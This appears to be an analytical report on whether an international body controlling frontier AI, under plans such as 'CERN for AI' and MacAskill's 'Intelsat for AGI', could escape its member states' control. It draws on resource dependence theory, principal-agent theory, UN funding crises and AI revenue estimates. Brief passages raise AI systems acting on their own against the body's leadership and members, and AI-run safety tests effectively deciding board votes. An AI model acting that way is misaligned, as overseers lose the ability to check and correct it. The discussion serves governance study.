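# Whether controlling frontier AI would free an international body from dependence on its member states

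## The kind of body in question and what it needs from states

An international organisation is a body that several states create by treaty to do something together. Examples include the United Nations and CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. They have their own offices, staff and budgets, but most rely on their member states for the means to act, and that reliance does much to keep them in check. A government that dislikes what an organisation is doing can withhold money, recall its experts or decline to carry out the organisation's decisions.

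Since 2023, some researchers and a few politicians have proposed an international organisation that would build or control frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems might be able to earn money and do skilled work, and member states may badly want them. The question is whether the organisation would still depend on its members, as international organisations usually do, or could do without them or make them depend on it.

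### The parts of an international organisation

A treaty sets out the organisation's purpose, who may join and how it takes decisions. A board of member states, such as a council or assembly, oversees the organisation and votes on its budget and main policies. An executive head, often called the director-general, runs the organisation from day to day with its permanent staff, the secretariat. In this report, "the leadership" means the executive head and senior managers. The distinction between the leadership and the board matters throughout because the leadership answers to the board, whose delegates answer to their governments.

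According to Chatham House, the British think tank, each member state sends two delegates to CERN's council, one for the government and one for the country's scientists, but has a single vote, and a simple majority decides. The founding convention also grants CERN the privileges and immunities of an intergovernmental organisation. Chatham House argues that these, together with direct payments from governments, make CERN better protected from political pressure than any national laboratory. An ordinary organisation like CERN therefore already has some autonomy, meaning a range of decisions it can take and carry out against its members' wishes. Frontier AI would matter if it made that range much wider.

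States normally supply international bodies with four things. The most obvious is money. CERN, for example, is funded by the governments of its member states, of which Chatham House counts 23. Staff also come from the members or from institutions they fund. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers from hundreds of universities and laboratories spent a decade designing and building CERN's largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider.

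The International Criminal Court clearly depends on states for enforcement. It has judges and prosecutors but no police, so it relies on governments to arrest the people it charges. Dependence on states for legitimacy, the general acceptance that an authority has the right to decide, is harder to see, but legitimacy usually begins with the consent that states give when they sign the treaty that creates the body. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* reports that Cairne, a confederation of European AI laboratories, lists six reasons for CERN's success. The first is its treaty, a source of both political legitimacy and financial stability.

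An AI body would also need physical resources, the largest being compute, meaning the specialised chips used to train and run AI models and the data centres that house them. Data centres need land and a great deal of electricity, and they must stand on some host state's territory. A normal secretariat needs nothing on this scale. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that the largest training run possible by 2030 would use tens of millions of top-end chips and five gigawatts of power, about the demand of a city of a million people. This projection assumed that more compute would keep producing better models. Training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who can read the weights and has enough compute can run the model, so the weights would be the body's most valuable possession and the easiest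 to steal.

### Proposals for a joint project

The phrase "CERN for AI" covers plans that have little else in common. Some people use it to mean an AI safety laboratory. In the version Chatham House describes, governments would pool chips, data and researchers, and the laboratory would produce tests, auditing tools and other public goods that companies have little reason to provide. It would probably not control the most capable systems itself, so it would depend on companies to show it how those systems work. Such a body could fall under the influence of large technology firms, as Chatham House warns, but it would have little means of freeing itself from its member states.

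In Brussels, "CERN for AI" has mostly meant a European competitor. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, proposed one in July 2024 to make Europe more competitive. The think tank Center for Future Generations (CFG 2024) then published a detailed plan for a laboratory with trustworthy AI as its scientific mission, and estimated that competitive computing would cost €35 billion over three years. This laboratory would be one developer among several, so a member that quarrelled with it could buy its AI elsewhere.

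Other writers want all frontier development in one place, which makes the question of dependence serious. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an American non-profit, described a single facility for frontier training runs, alongside an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Only countries that agreed to verifiable rules on computing could accumulate large amounts of it. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage proposed merging the existing frontier efforts into one secure and transparent project. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* proposes the most exclusive version, which would create the world's only advanced AI facility, ban advanced models everywhere else, and give every member country a share of the benefits.

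The membership varies as much as the purpose does. Belfield's version is a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would start with a pilot, grow as the pilot proved itself, absorb the remaining frontier projects and only then seek agreements with adversaries. The main inducement to join would be access to advanced chips. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, goes the other way and puts the two rivals together in a joint US–Chinese laboratory called OpenSeek. Its staff would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values, and the two governments would divide the computing power for running the models roughly equally. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, an early survey of the options, published in 2023| 

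by a group of researchers, also covers bodies that would build nothing, such as one to set standards and perhaps check compliance. The nearest thing to a joint builder in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* is a Frontier AI Collaborative, whose job would be to spread access to cutting-edge systems.

*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy 2025), from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, examines how such a laboratory might operate. It compares the laboratory with a purely national "AGI Manhattan Project". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work. For the laboratory's operating rules and decision-making, the paper draws on Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, and adds measures against leaks and plans for responding to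 global threats. The analogy is useful for containment but less so for a laboratory whose owners want to use and sell what it makes.

The most concrete plan is "Intelsat for AGI", which the philosopher William MacAskill set out in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Intelsat was the international organisation that built and owned the first global communications satellite system. The nine founding members of MacAskill's version would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to chip supply. Other countries, including China, could join later, and companies could buy non-voting shares.

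The body would contract one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to write the software, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would give up frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty bars them from training a model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations unless the body approves and can check that the model will not be able to automate much of AI research. The United States would hold a narrow majority of the votes, but major decisions would need a larger majority.

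MacAskill says the specifics are almost certainly wrong, and his worries include bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power. The draft treaty is an interim one, which members would have to replace within five years of the arrival of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner.

### The question in two forms

One party depends on another when it needs something the other controls. The dependence is greater when the thing is more important and harder to get elsewhere. An international body and its member states depend on each other, and resource dependence theory, a school of thought about organisations, holds that power comes from the balance between these two dependences. Controlling frontier AI could shift that balance by making the body need its members less or by making them need it more.

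The body might stop needing its members if it earned more from selling the use of its models than it spent, and if AI systems did most of the work national experts used to do. Threatening to withhold its contribution would then give a government little leverage.

The members might also become unable to do without the body. A state whose hospitals, tax offices and armed forces run on the body's models may find it harder to leave than to accept a decision it hates. This could happen even if governments still provided the body's whole budget. Members would lose their leverage over a body that was rich and fully staffed by machines, but they might still not depend on it if they could get equally good AI from someone else.

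MacAskill's plan bears on both forms. The body would pay out profits in proportion to investment, so he expects it to earn its own money, and its members would have agreed to stop building a substitute. Countries outside the project that kept to its rules would receive cheap, restricted access to the models and a share of the equity, while countries that broke them would lose all AI-related trade. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) goes further and suggests that after a large enough intelligence explosion (a rapid run of AI systems improving AI), the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. This is a conjecture, and it depends on an explosion that may not happen on that scale. But the series favours an international project and still treats the possibility as a reason for temporary arrangements and for reassuring outsiders about their sovereignty.

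Capture means that one member or a few control the body against the interests of the rest. It differs from independence from states, because a captured body still does what one or more of its members want. The other members may not notice much difference, but the two problems need different remedies. MacAskill would split the model weights among the founders and give their leaders switches that could shut down the data centres. He justifies both measures by the risk that the United States might seize the project. Whether they would also restrain the body's own leadership if it acted for itself is a separate question.

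The other danger is that the AI systems act on their own, against the wishes of both the body's leadership and its members. If the body instead escaped its members' control, people would still be in charge of it, though not the people the members wanted. Even a body that states held tightly could lose control of its AI.

### Who controls frontier AI now

No international organisation builds or controls frontier AI, so nobody has seen how such a body would deal with its members. Private companies build and control it, and Chatham House notes that most of the leading ones are in the United States and China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) holds that no middle power can match either country's AI capabilities alone. Researchers can measure what current AI systems do and how existing organisations behave, but applying the record of CERN or Intelsat to an AI body is argument by analogy,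 and any claim about a body with AI far beyond today's is conjecture.

Most of what governments signed on AI in 2026 did not concern an international body that would control frontier AI. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reported that 29 countries signed a treaty in July to create that organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. It has the legal form of an international organisation, but it controls no frontier AI. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body. The call concerned overseeing frontier AI rather than building it.

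More declarations have followed. In October the United States and 16 other countries endorsed a plan to use AI in science and widen researchers' access to computing (IANS, *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push*, 2026). In November the United States and nine partners agreed to protect the supply chains behind AI (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). By then Washington and Beijing, the two governments that OpenSeek would join in one laboratory, had discussed a mechanism for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet working. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, did call in a speech for coalitions of like-minded countries to build AI as well as govern it (Chatham House, *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?*, 2026).

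CERN, a treaty organisation, agreed in October to develop an AI model with the French company Mistral. The model, Flare, is specialised for collider physics and will learn from billions of simulated particle collisions instead of text. CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* gives no budget or timetable.

The closest thing to a joint project is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched on 2 December 2026 with the European Commission's support. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes a non-profit research laboratory with more than €1 billion in initial funding, of which private partners have committed €800 million over five years. The participating countries plan to add 100 million hours of chip time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously, compared with the tens of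 millions in Belfield's estimate for 2030.

Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that the seven states behind the laboratory are preparing a consortium under EU law, which will pool their computing capacity and be the laboratory's shareholder. The laboratory will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. It intends to work on models of the physical world, simulation and new learning methods, so it is not trying to build the leading general-purpose system. It will still depend on states, because its computing time will come from public machines, and it will also depend on companies for most of the announced money. The founders expect to name further contributors when operations begin, in the second quarter of 2027.

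## Two theories of why member states keep control

How much control governments and companies will have over the European laboratory EFAI depends on what it could do if they stopped supplying it. Two theories deal with this question. Resource dependence theory explains control by who needs what from whom. Principal–agent theory, which political scientists borrowed from economics, is about what happens when one party delegates a task to another and then tries to control how it is done.

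### Power and need

The American sociologist Richard Emerson thought that people talked about power carelessly. To call someone powerful means little, he argued, until we know over whom, because a person who dominates one neighbour may defer to another. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, treated power as a property of a relationship and derived it from dependence. A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants the things that B can grant or deny, and falls with how easily A can get them elsewhere. The cost of going elsewhere counts too. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. Emerson then set the two equal:

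- power of A over B = dependence of B on A
- power of B over A = dependence of A on B

He did not claim to know the exact formula that turns wanting and availability into dependence, only the direction in which each one pushes.

Since there are two equations, each side can have power over the other, and Emerson called the difference between these two amounts of power the power advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI body's dependence on a large member state is 5 and the member's dependence on the body is 2, so the member has an advantage of 3. If the body starts to earn its own money and its dependence falls to 2, the advantage disappears, even though the member's dependence has not changed. If the member's dependence then rises to 5, the body has an advantage of 3.

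Power in this sense is a potential that shows only when one side demands something the other does not want to give, so years of friendly board meetings would tell us little about who would win a dispute. Equal dependence does not cancel power out, because two parties that need each other badly can each exert a great deal of control over the other.

Emerson thought lopsided relationships were unstable and listed four ways to even them up. The weaker party can care less about what the stronger party provides, find another supplier, give the stronger party more reason to value the relationship (his example is status), or join with others so that the stronger party has no alternative. A member state facing a dominant AI body might use its models less, buy from a company, offer the body recognition, or vote as a bloc with the other members. In Emerson's account, weak parties that deal with each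 other form a coalition only when they act as a single party towards the stronger one.

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied these ideas to organisations in their 1978 book *The External Control of Organizations*, the main statement of resource dependence theory. They gave three conditions for one organisation's dependence on another, which Jaquette explains for university students in *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*.

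A resource's importance to an organisation depends on its share of the organisation's total inputs or outputs, and on whether the organisation could keep operating without it. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Nienhüser, 2008) points out that a resource can be a tiny part of total costs and still be critical. For example, an export licence for chips might cost an AI body almost nothing, yet the body might be unable to operate without it.

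Discretion is the holder's freedom to decide who gets the resource and how they use it. Jaquette's example is electricity. Every organisation needs it, but a power company cannot simply refuse to sell it. A government that can declare an emergency and ration power has more discretion than the company.

AcaWiki's *The external control of organizations* lists the remaining condition as the concentration of resource control, meaning how few others could supply the same resource. A member that pays a tenth of the budget has little hold over the body if nine others would cover the gap.

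Pfeffer and Salancik also described how managers respond. An organisation can comply with the resource holder's demands, but Nienhüser notes that this invites more, because others see that pressure works. It can also hide what it is doing, look for other suppliers, or try to weaken those who control it. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, describe another tactic, giving the supplier a seat on the board, which trades some sovereignty for support. An international organisation's main suppliers sit on its board from the start. If managers want survival, stability and autonomy, as Davis and Cobb assume, the leaders of an AI body would probably look for income outside its membership even if they had no great ambitions.

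Scholars disagree about how well the evidence supports the theory. Nienhüser judged it well confirmed, but found that it does not predict when an organisation will give in or resist. Davis and Cobb are more critical of the original studies, which compared whole industries, because a pattern that holds between industries may not hold between firms. The book even reported on directors shared by competing firms, a practice that American law had banned since 1914. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry et al., 2013) takes up the complaint, citing Pfeffer himself, that the theory had become "little more than an appealing metaphor". Much of this research concerns companies, so applying it to a treaty organisation relies on analogy.

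### Delegation and its controls

Resource dependence theory explains why member states have power over an international body, and principal–agent theory describes how they use it. A principal delegates by giving an agent conditional authority to act on its behalf. *Delegation under anarchy* (2009, first published in 2006), a chapter by Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, applies the theory to international organisations, with states as the principals. The political scientist Mark Pollack used it to study the institutions of the European Union. Member states usually act through a board, so they form a collective principal and must agree among themselves before they can give the agent new instructions.

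Member states could in theory write instructions so detailed that the agent had nothing left to decide, but the agent often knows more than they do. The American Interest's *Principled Agents* (2013) makes the point that in organisations generally, the people lower down have the expertise and local knowledge, so the boss has to leave them some discretion while keeping broad control. A board of diplomats in charge of a frontier AI laboratory would have this problem badly, since few of them could say in advance which results should stop a training run. Whatever they left open would allow agency slack, which is action by the agent that departs from what those who appointed it want. Slack can be as mild as doing too little work or as serious as pursuing a different policy.

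Member states have five main controls:

- The mandate sets out what the body may do and what it may not.
- Monitoring, through reports, audits and inspections, tells the board what the leadership has done.
- Appointment lets the members choose the executive head and refuse to renew the contract.
- The budget lets them decide how much the body can spend, and often on what.
- Sanctions follow a breach, and range from a reprimand to dismissal, a narrower mandate or the closing of the body.

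Disagreement among the members weakens all of these controls, because a divided board finds it hard to use them. Suppose five members each want the body to reserve a different share of its computing for public research: 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent. Each prefers figures closer to its own. The leadership picks a figure, which stands unless the board votes for another. If three votes are enough to change it, only 30 per cent will stand, because at least three members would prefer 30 to any other figure. If the board needs four votes, the leadership can choose anything from 20 to 40, because no change would win four votes. If the board needs all five, anything from 10 to 50 will stand. If every member wanted 30 per cent, the leadership would have to choose it under all three rules.

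The leadership therefore has more slack when the members' wishes are further apart and when they need a larger majority to overrule it. MacAskill's design requires a larger majority for major decisions, which protects the smaller members from the United States, but if the board also needed that majority to reverse the leadership, the rule would protect the leadership from the board. When members are divided, the leadership can also play them off against each other. *Resource Dependence Theory Part II, Managing*, another set of lecture notes on Pfeffer and Salancik, includes the tactic of using one provider's demands to avoid another's.

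### What gives the controls their force

Both theories apply when the board tries to use a control, because a control works only while the body needs something that its member states can withhold. A budget cut works if the body cannot replace the money, and recalling experts works if it cannot replace the experts. A narrower mandate constrains leaders only if they fear the consequences of ignoring it. Monitoring can reveal a breach, but a board with nothing to withhold can then only complain.

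The members' right to appoint or dismiss a director-general does not depend on who funds the body, but a dismissal takes effect only if the staff, the banks and the operators of the data centres treat it as valid. According to Nienhüser, Pfeffer and Salancik held that outsiders control an organisation through the choice of its executives, and that those with power over critical resources use it to influence that choice. An AI body that lived on sales to companies and foreign governments might then come to have leaders who suited its customers, even if the treaty left the vote with the members. This is conjecture, but it suggests that the members' right to appoint may lose value as their control over the budget does.

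A reasonable objection is that people also obey because they think they should. The staff of a rich AI body might accept the board's orders because they believed in the treaty. Emerson's theory allowed for this, since he treated authority as power that a group's members support, within limits they set. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty would support the demand, but cannot make the professor polish the dean's car. This kind of obedience could survive the loss of financial control. However, a government would find it much harder to check in advance how loyal the staff would be than how much money the body had in the bank.

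### Scoring an AI body

The table below applies the three conditions to an AI body's dependence on its member states. **The scores are illustrative** and unmeasured judgements on a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Each cell gives a score before the body has frontier AI and a score after. "Before" means a body with a treaty, offices and a small research programme. "After" assumes the body has future models that sell widely and can do most of its experts' work. Concentration here means how far the member states together control the supply. The last column takes the lowest of the three scores, because a resource gives its holder little leverage if the body hardly needs it, the holder cannot withhold it, or others will provide it.

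| Input from member states | Importance | Discretion | Concentration | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 1 | 2 → 1 |
| Expert staff | 3 → 1 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 1 |
| Enforcement | 3 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 2 |
| Legitimacy | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| Land, electricity and chips | 1 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 1 → 3 | 1 → 3 |

The body would still need money, probably far more than before, but it could get it from customers. It would need fewer human experts. It might enforce some decisions by cutting off access to its models, though only states would have police and armies. Good results might win it some public support that governments do not control, but it would still depend on a treaty for its legal existence.

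The need for land, electricity and chips would make an international body more dependent on its member states. A small research programme can run on rented machines, but only a few states can provide what a frontier developer needs.

If these scores are roughly right, frontier AI would not free the body from states in general. It would weaken the controls that all members share through the budget and the supply of experts, and give more leverage to the few members that host data centres or control the chip supply. The other members could lose their own hold on the body while it came to depend more on the strongest members.

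Some of the scores depend heavily on the assumption about sales. If several companies sold equally good models, the body would earn less and might need its members' contributions. The table also leaves out the other half of Emerson's pair of equations, which is what the members need from the body, including what a member would lose by leaving.

### How far existing organisations have grown

Heldt and Schmidtke (2017), in *Measuring the Empowerment of International Organizations*, divide an organisation's power into the tasks states give it, the range of issues it covers, and its capabilities, meaning money and staff. They call the growth of these over time empowerment, and stress that it can happen without a change to the organisation's treaty. They collected yearly data on the capabilities of six organisations, none with frontier AI, from their founding to 2015.

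Their measure separates what the rules allow from what the organisation has. For money, an organisation gets one point for each of the following that its rules allow: income beyond voluntary contributions from members, compulsory contributions, fees for services, gifts from outsiders, and taxes or similar levies. Its staffing rules are scored from 1, where the members must jointly approve most appointments, to 4, where they need not. Its actual capabilities are measured by yearly income in constant dollars and the number of permanent staff.

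| Organisation | Permanent staff at founding | Permanent staff in 2015 | Income in 2015 (constant US$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 2,141 | 34,705 | over 28.2 billion |
| World Bank Group | 72 | over 15,000 | 38.7 billion |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | 259 | 6,233 | 349 million |
| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | 100 | 2,611 | 47.5 billion |
| UNESCO | 600 | 1,734 | 84 million |
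| World Trade Organization (WTO) | 10 | 645 | 29 million |

The European Union's first figure is for its predecessor, the European Coal and Steel Community, and the WTO's is for the secretariat of the earlier trade agreement, GATT.

All six organisations grew, although the formal rules barely changed over the whole period. Generous rules did not make an organisation rich either. UNESCO and the WHO may take money from almost any source but have fairly little, while the European Union, whose income was 12 million dollars in 1958, grew under tighter rules. Income seemed to follow the number of tasks and the type of issue more closely than it followed the rules, and the three richest organisations all work at least partly in economics and finance. Heldt and Schmidtke rated only the World Bank Group strong on both money and staff. They judged that the WTO had lost power in its individual tasks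 because its work had expanded faster than its resources. They chose six well-known cases and do not claim that the pattern holds for others.

Careful limits in the treaty may not stop an AI body from growing. A right to charge fees counts for only one point on the index, but it could largely determine whether a body that sold frontier AI was rich or poor.

The measure counts resources, however, without considering who could take them away. In 2015 the WHO received 277 million dollars, almost 80 per cent of its income, from external sources, among them the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation. This raises the WHO's score, but under Pfeffer and Salancik's conditions the WHO may only have exchanged one dependence for another. The staff figure would also mislead, because an AI body with 300 employees and thousands of AI workers would rank below the WTO. A better test might be how many months the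 body could keep running if its members withdrew their support.

### Independence without a separate leadership

Both theories treat the body as something apart from its members, with a leadership that has wishes of its own. The political scientist Thomas Gehring objects that an organisation can become independent even if its member states take every decision themselves. Gehring (2023), in *International Organizations as Group Actors*, looks at organisations with a small secretariat or none, such as the G20, and at parts of larger ones, such as the UN Security Council. By independence he means that the organisation's ways of forming beliefs, setting goals, deciding and acting are distinct from those of its members. (Autonomy, in his terms, is the effect this has on the decisions.)

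An organisation's independence from its members is a matter of degree. At one end, its beliefs are the sum of what its members already think, and it decides by bargaining. At the other, a separate expert committee weighs the evidence, including evidence from outsiders, and the board has to apply detailed criteria that leave little room for any state's preferences. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, has moved some way towards the second. Gehring argues that its clear goal and scientific committees have heavily influenced what its members decide.

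He shows how far this can go with an example from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. Three members must decide on a climate measure, which they should adopt if it is technically feasible and suits the organisation's goal. Member A thinks it is feasible but unsuitable. Member B thinks it is suitable but not feasible. Member C thinks it is both feasible and suitable. If they vote on the measure itself, A and B reject it. If the rules make them vote on each criterion separately, A and C find it feasible, B and C find it suitable, and the measure passes, although two of the three members oppose it. This happens without a director-general or anyone else disobeying the members.

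An AI body might well have rules of this kind. Its treaty could require the board to release a model if it passed certain safety tests and its release would benefit the members as a whole. The board might then have to release or withhold a model against the wishes of most governments. Dismissing the leadership would change nothing, and cutting the budget would mainly hurt the members' own project. To change the outcome, the members would again have to reach agreement, this time on new criteria.

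Gehring also draws on the sociologist James Coleman, who argued that when a group pools a resource, its members give up the right to use it on their own. In plans like MacAskill's, members would pool the right to train frontier models. If the board could not agree on a training run, no member could carry it out alone.

Gehring's argument is conceptual, and his cases illustrate it but do not test it. He also notes that independence can be consistent with what the members want. States may deliberately limit their own power over a body so that no government can bargain its way around a safety rule. Such a body could resist each member's wishes on a given day while remaining under their joint control. The risk of losing that control is greater if the body's own AI systems produce the evidence on which the board votes. If governments could not check a safety test themselves, they would still vote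 on whether the model had passed, but whoever ran the test would in effect have decided the outcome.

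## Replacing members' contributions with AI revenue

Money looks like the easiest member-state contribution for an AI body to replace, because the body would have something valuable to sell. It is less clear whether the income would also free it from its members' control. Governments use money to steer international organisations in several ways, and an organisation with its own income avoids only some of them.

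### Dues, gifts and withheld payments

Governments fund international organisations mainly through assessed and voluntary contributions. Assessed contributions are dues that each state owes under the organisation's rules. Voluntary contributions are gifts, which a state can stop giving without breaking any rule. The UN bases the dues for its regular budget, which covers its core staff and programmes, on each country's income, population and debt. The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse* (2026) puts the American share at 22 per cent and the Chinese share at 20 per cent. The 2026 budget is $3.45 billion, so the United States owes about $760 million for the year.

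Donors can steer an organisation more precisely through gifts, because they can earmark the money for one programme or country. Goetz and Patz, in *Resourcing International Organizations*, describe the spread of trust funds inside existing organisations, each governed by its own set of donors. A few governments or foundations can then direct part of an organisation's work without winning a vote on its board. Donors can also influence appointments. Völkerrechtsblog's *Balancing Act* (2025) cites a legal scholar who observes that the head of UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, is always an American and connects this to the American share of its voluntary income.

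Withholding dues breaks the rules, but the penalties are mild. A UN member that falls two years behind loses its vote in the General Assembly, as Venezuela did with arrears of $38 million. A large contributor can win substantial concessions in return for paying. In 1986 the United States announced that it would withhold part of its dues until the UN changed how it decided budget matters. The committee that reviews the UN's programmes then made consensus its formal practice, according to Völkerrechtsblog. The Assembly could still adopt a budget by a two-thirds majority, but large contributors had become much harder to outvote in the committee.

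### The American arrears of 2025 and 2026

The United States has recently applied the same kind of financial pressure much more forcefully. The Nation Thailand's *What happens if the UN goes bankrupt?* (2026) reports that in 2025 the country paid none of its dues for the UN's core budget and only about 30 per cent of the projected peacekeeping budget. In January 2026 President Trump ordered his departments to stop taking part in and funding 66 bodies, 31 of them UN entities and 35 outside the UN, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). The United States also formally left the World Health Organization that month, though the WHO's lawyers hold that it still owes its dues for 2024 and 2025.

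António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told ambassadors at the end of January that the organisation faced "imminent financial collapse" and could run out of cash by July. It did not collapse, and the United States paid $725 million towards the regular budget in September and $102 million for peacekeeping, but still owed more than $4 billion, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). India's delegate told the UN's budget committee that members owed $1.46 billion in regular dues and that one state owed over 90 per cent of that. By then 141 members had paid in full, five more than a year earlier.

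The UN's 2026 budget was $270 million lower than its 2025 budget, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*, and Babs-Kufeji's *Jimoh Ibrahim-led UN Committee Considers $3.3bn Budget* (2026) reports that 3,116 regular-budget posts were removed. For 2027, Guterres has proposed $3.3 billion, or $3.4 billion with large building projects. The UN also looked for minor savings, and Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026) reports that it saved money over the summer by keeping its headquarters warmer than some staff liked.

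The pressure changed how much the UN does, but it is less clear that it changed what the UN does. Cutting a budget is a crude way to get a particular decision, and the cuts also hurt the members that had paid. Those members might welcome an AI body with its own income, because it would protect them from pressure by the largest contributor. But their own contributions would also give them less influence, and they might notice this only when they next wanted to stop the body from doing something.

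### Organisations that already earn their income

The source of an organisation's money affects how it works as well as how much it can do. In *How Financial Resources Affect the Autonomy of International Public Administrations*, Ege and Bauer (2017) used financial and staffing data from 15 UN agencies over time. Agencies that received more voluntary money employed more people. But the larger the share of an agency's income that was voluntary, the more it reduced its proportion of permanent staff in the following years. Ege and Bauer interpret this as managers adapting to insecure funding, and think it matters for staff autonomy because people on short contracts are easier to pressure.

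These measurements cover only staffing, so they don't show whether the agencies with fewer permanent staff gave in to their donors more often. They do suggest that total funding is a poor guide to autonomy. AI revenue might be as insecure as gifts, because customers can leave when a rival releases a better model. But a body that had replaced many of its staff with AI would have fewer careers to protect, so the mechanism Ege and Bauer found might be weaker there.

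Some international organisations already fund themselves mostly from their own earnings. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency in Geneva, runs the systems through which inventors and companies apply for patents and trade marks in many countries at once. Its income is roughly half a billion Swiss francs a year. Well over nine-tenths of that comes from applicants' fees, and only a few per cent comes from member states' dues.

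WIPO's members still approve its budget, set its main fees and choose its director general. In 2020 the United States campaigned against the Chinese candidate for director general, and the members chose Daren Tang of Singapore without anyone needing to threaten WIPO's income. The fees also depend on the members' laws. Inventors pay WIPO because national patent offices will accept applications filed through it, so its income would shrink if large states stopped accepting them.

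The World Bank's main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, earns money by borrowing tens of billions of dollars a year through bond sales and lending it to governments at a slightly higher rate. It keeps part of the profit as reserves. Its member states have paid in only a small part of the capital they signed up for and have promised the rest if the bank ever cannot pay its bondholders. The bank has never had to ask for that money, but the promise helps it borrow at lower interest rates.

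States still govern this bank. Their representatives approve its loans and decide how much of its profit it may keep. The United States holds around a sixth of the votes, enough to block a change to the founding articles, which needs 85 per cent. Private lenders have gained influence too. Goetz and Patz cite research showing that credit-rating agencies, whose ratings affect development banks' borrowing costs, have pushed the banks' lending away from their original mandates. So a bank that needs little cash from its members can still depend on their guarantee and on bond investors' opinion of it.

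An AI body would resemble WIPO in selling a service and the World Bank in needing a great deal of capital. Neither organisation shows that earned income frees an international body from dependence on its members. But they are weak evidence about a body that sells something its members might find hard to do without, because neither of them does.

### How much AI could earn

OpenAI and Anthropic each now appear to have annual sales of about twenty times the UN's regular budget. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) cites unnamed sources for the figure in its title. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) gives a similar figure for Anthropic at the end of July. Either company's sales would be in the same range as the income of the whole UN system, including the WHO, UNICEF and peacekeeping, which was very roughly $70 billion a year in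 the early 2020s.

The comparison is rough because these figures measure different things, and neither company's figure comes from audited accounts. A run rate scales recent sales, often a single month's, up to a full year. Press reports put OpenAI's run rate at just over $40 billion six weeks before the Axios report, so either sales jumped or the sources counted differently. The UN's regular budget is the amount its members have authorised it to spend, while the system-wide total is income that the organisations recorded in their accounts.

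Sales are also a poor guide to what remains after costs. Although OpenAI sells about as much as the UN system takes in, Bloomberg reported, in a story Reuters repeated, that the company was seeking at least $30 billion of new investment in September 2026.

A simple cash-flow test shows why. A body pays for itself if its revenue, less the cost of running its existing models and offices, covers the capital cost of the next model. That capital cost includes the chips, the data centres and the training run. All the figures must cover the same period. Written out:

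surplus = revenue − running cost − capital cost of the next model

The figures in this table are hypothetical and in billions of dollars.

| Case | Revenue | Running cost | Next model | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest sales | 65 | 30 | 60 | −25 |
| Strong sales | 110 | 30 | 60 | +20 |
| Strong sales, more expensive next model | 110 | 30 | 100 | −20 |
| Strong sales, then a boycott | 80 | 25 | 60 | −5 |

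With modest sales, the body has 35 left after running costs but needs 60 for the next model, so it is 25 short. Member states could supply the difference and attach conditions. With strong sales, the body has 80 left and can pay for the next model with 20 to spare. At these costs, it breaks even at revenue of 90.

The third case matters because the body would have to pass the test again for every new model. A body that easily paid for one model might need its members' money for the next if capital costs grew faster than sales. The much larger training runs in MacAskill's plan would make the test harder. The body could train smaller models instead, but it might then lose customers.

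Customers could not go elsewhere if the body had a monopoly. Under a plan like MAGIC, which bans advanced models everywhere else, the body could charge high prices and would probably pass the test. But its monopoly would depend on governments enforcing the ban on their own territory, so the body would still depend on its members even if it no longer needed their money. If one large state let its companies compete, prices would fall and the surplus could vanish.

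The body would have nothing to sell until its first model was ready, so somebody else would have to pay for that model. The members' financial leverage would be greatest during that period.

### Who could still interrupt the income

Even if the body passed the test comfortably, many of its customers would be in the member states. Treaties usually exempt an international organisation from direct taxes, but a government could tax the customers' purchases. It could forbid its ministries to buy from the body, which might matter a lot if governments were the largest customers. It could also block the service.

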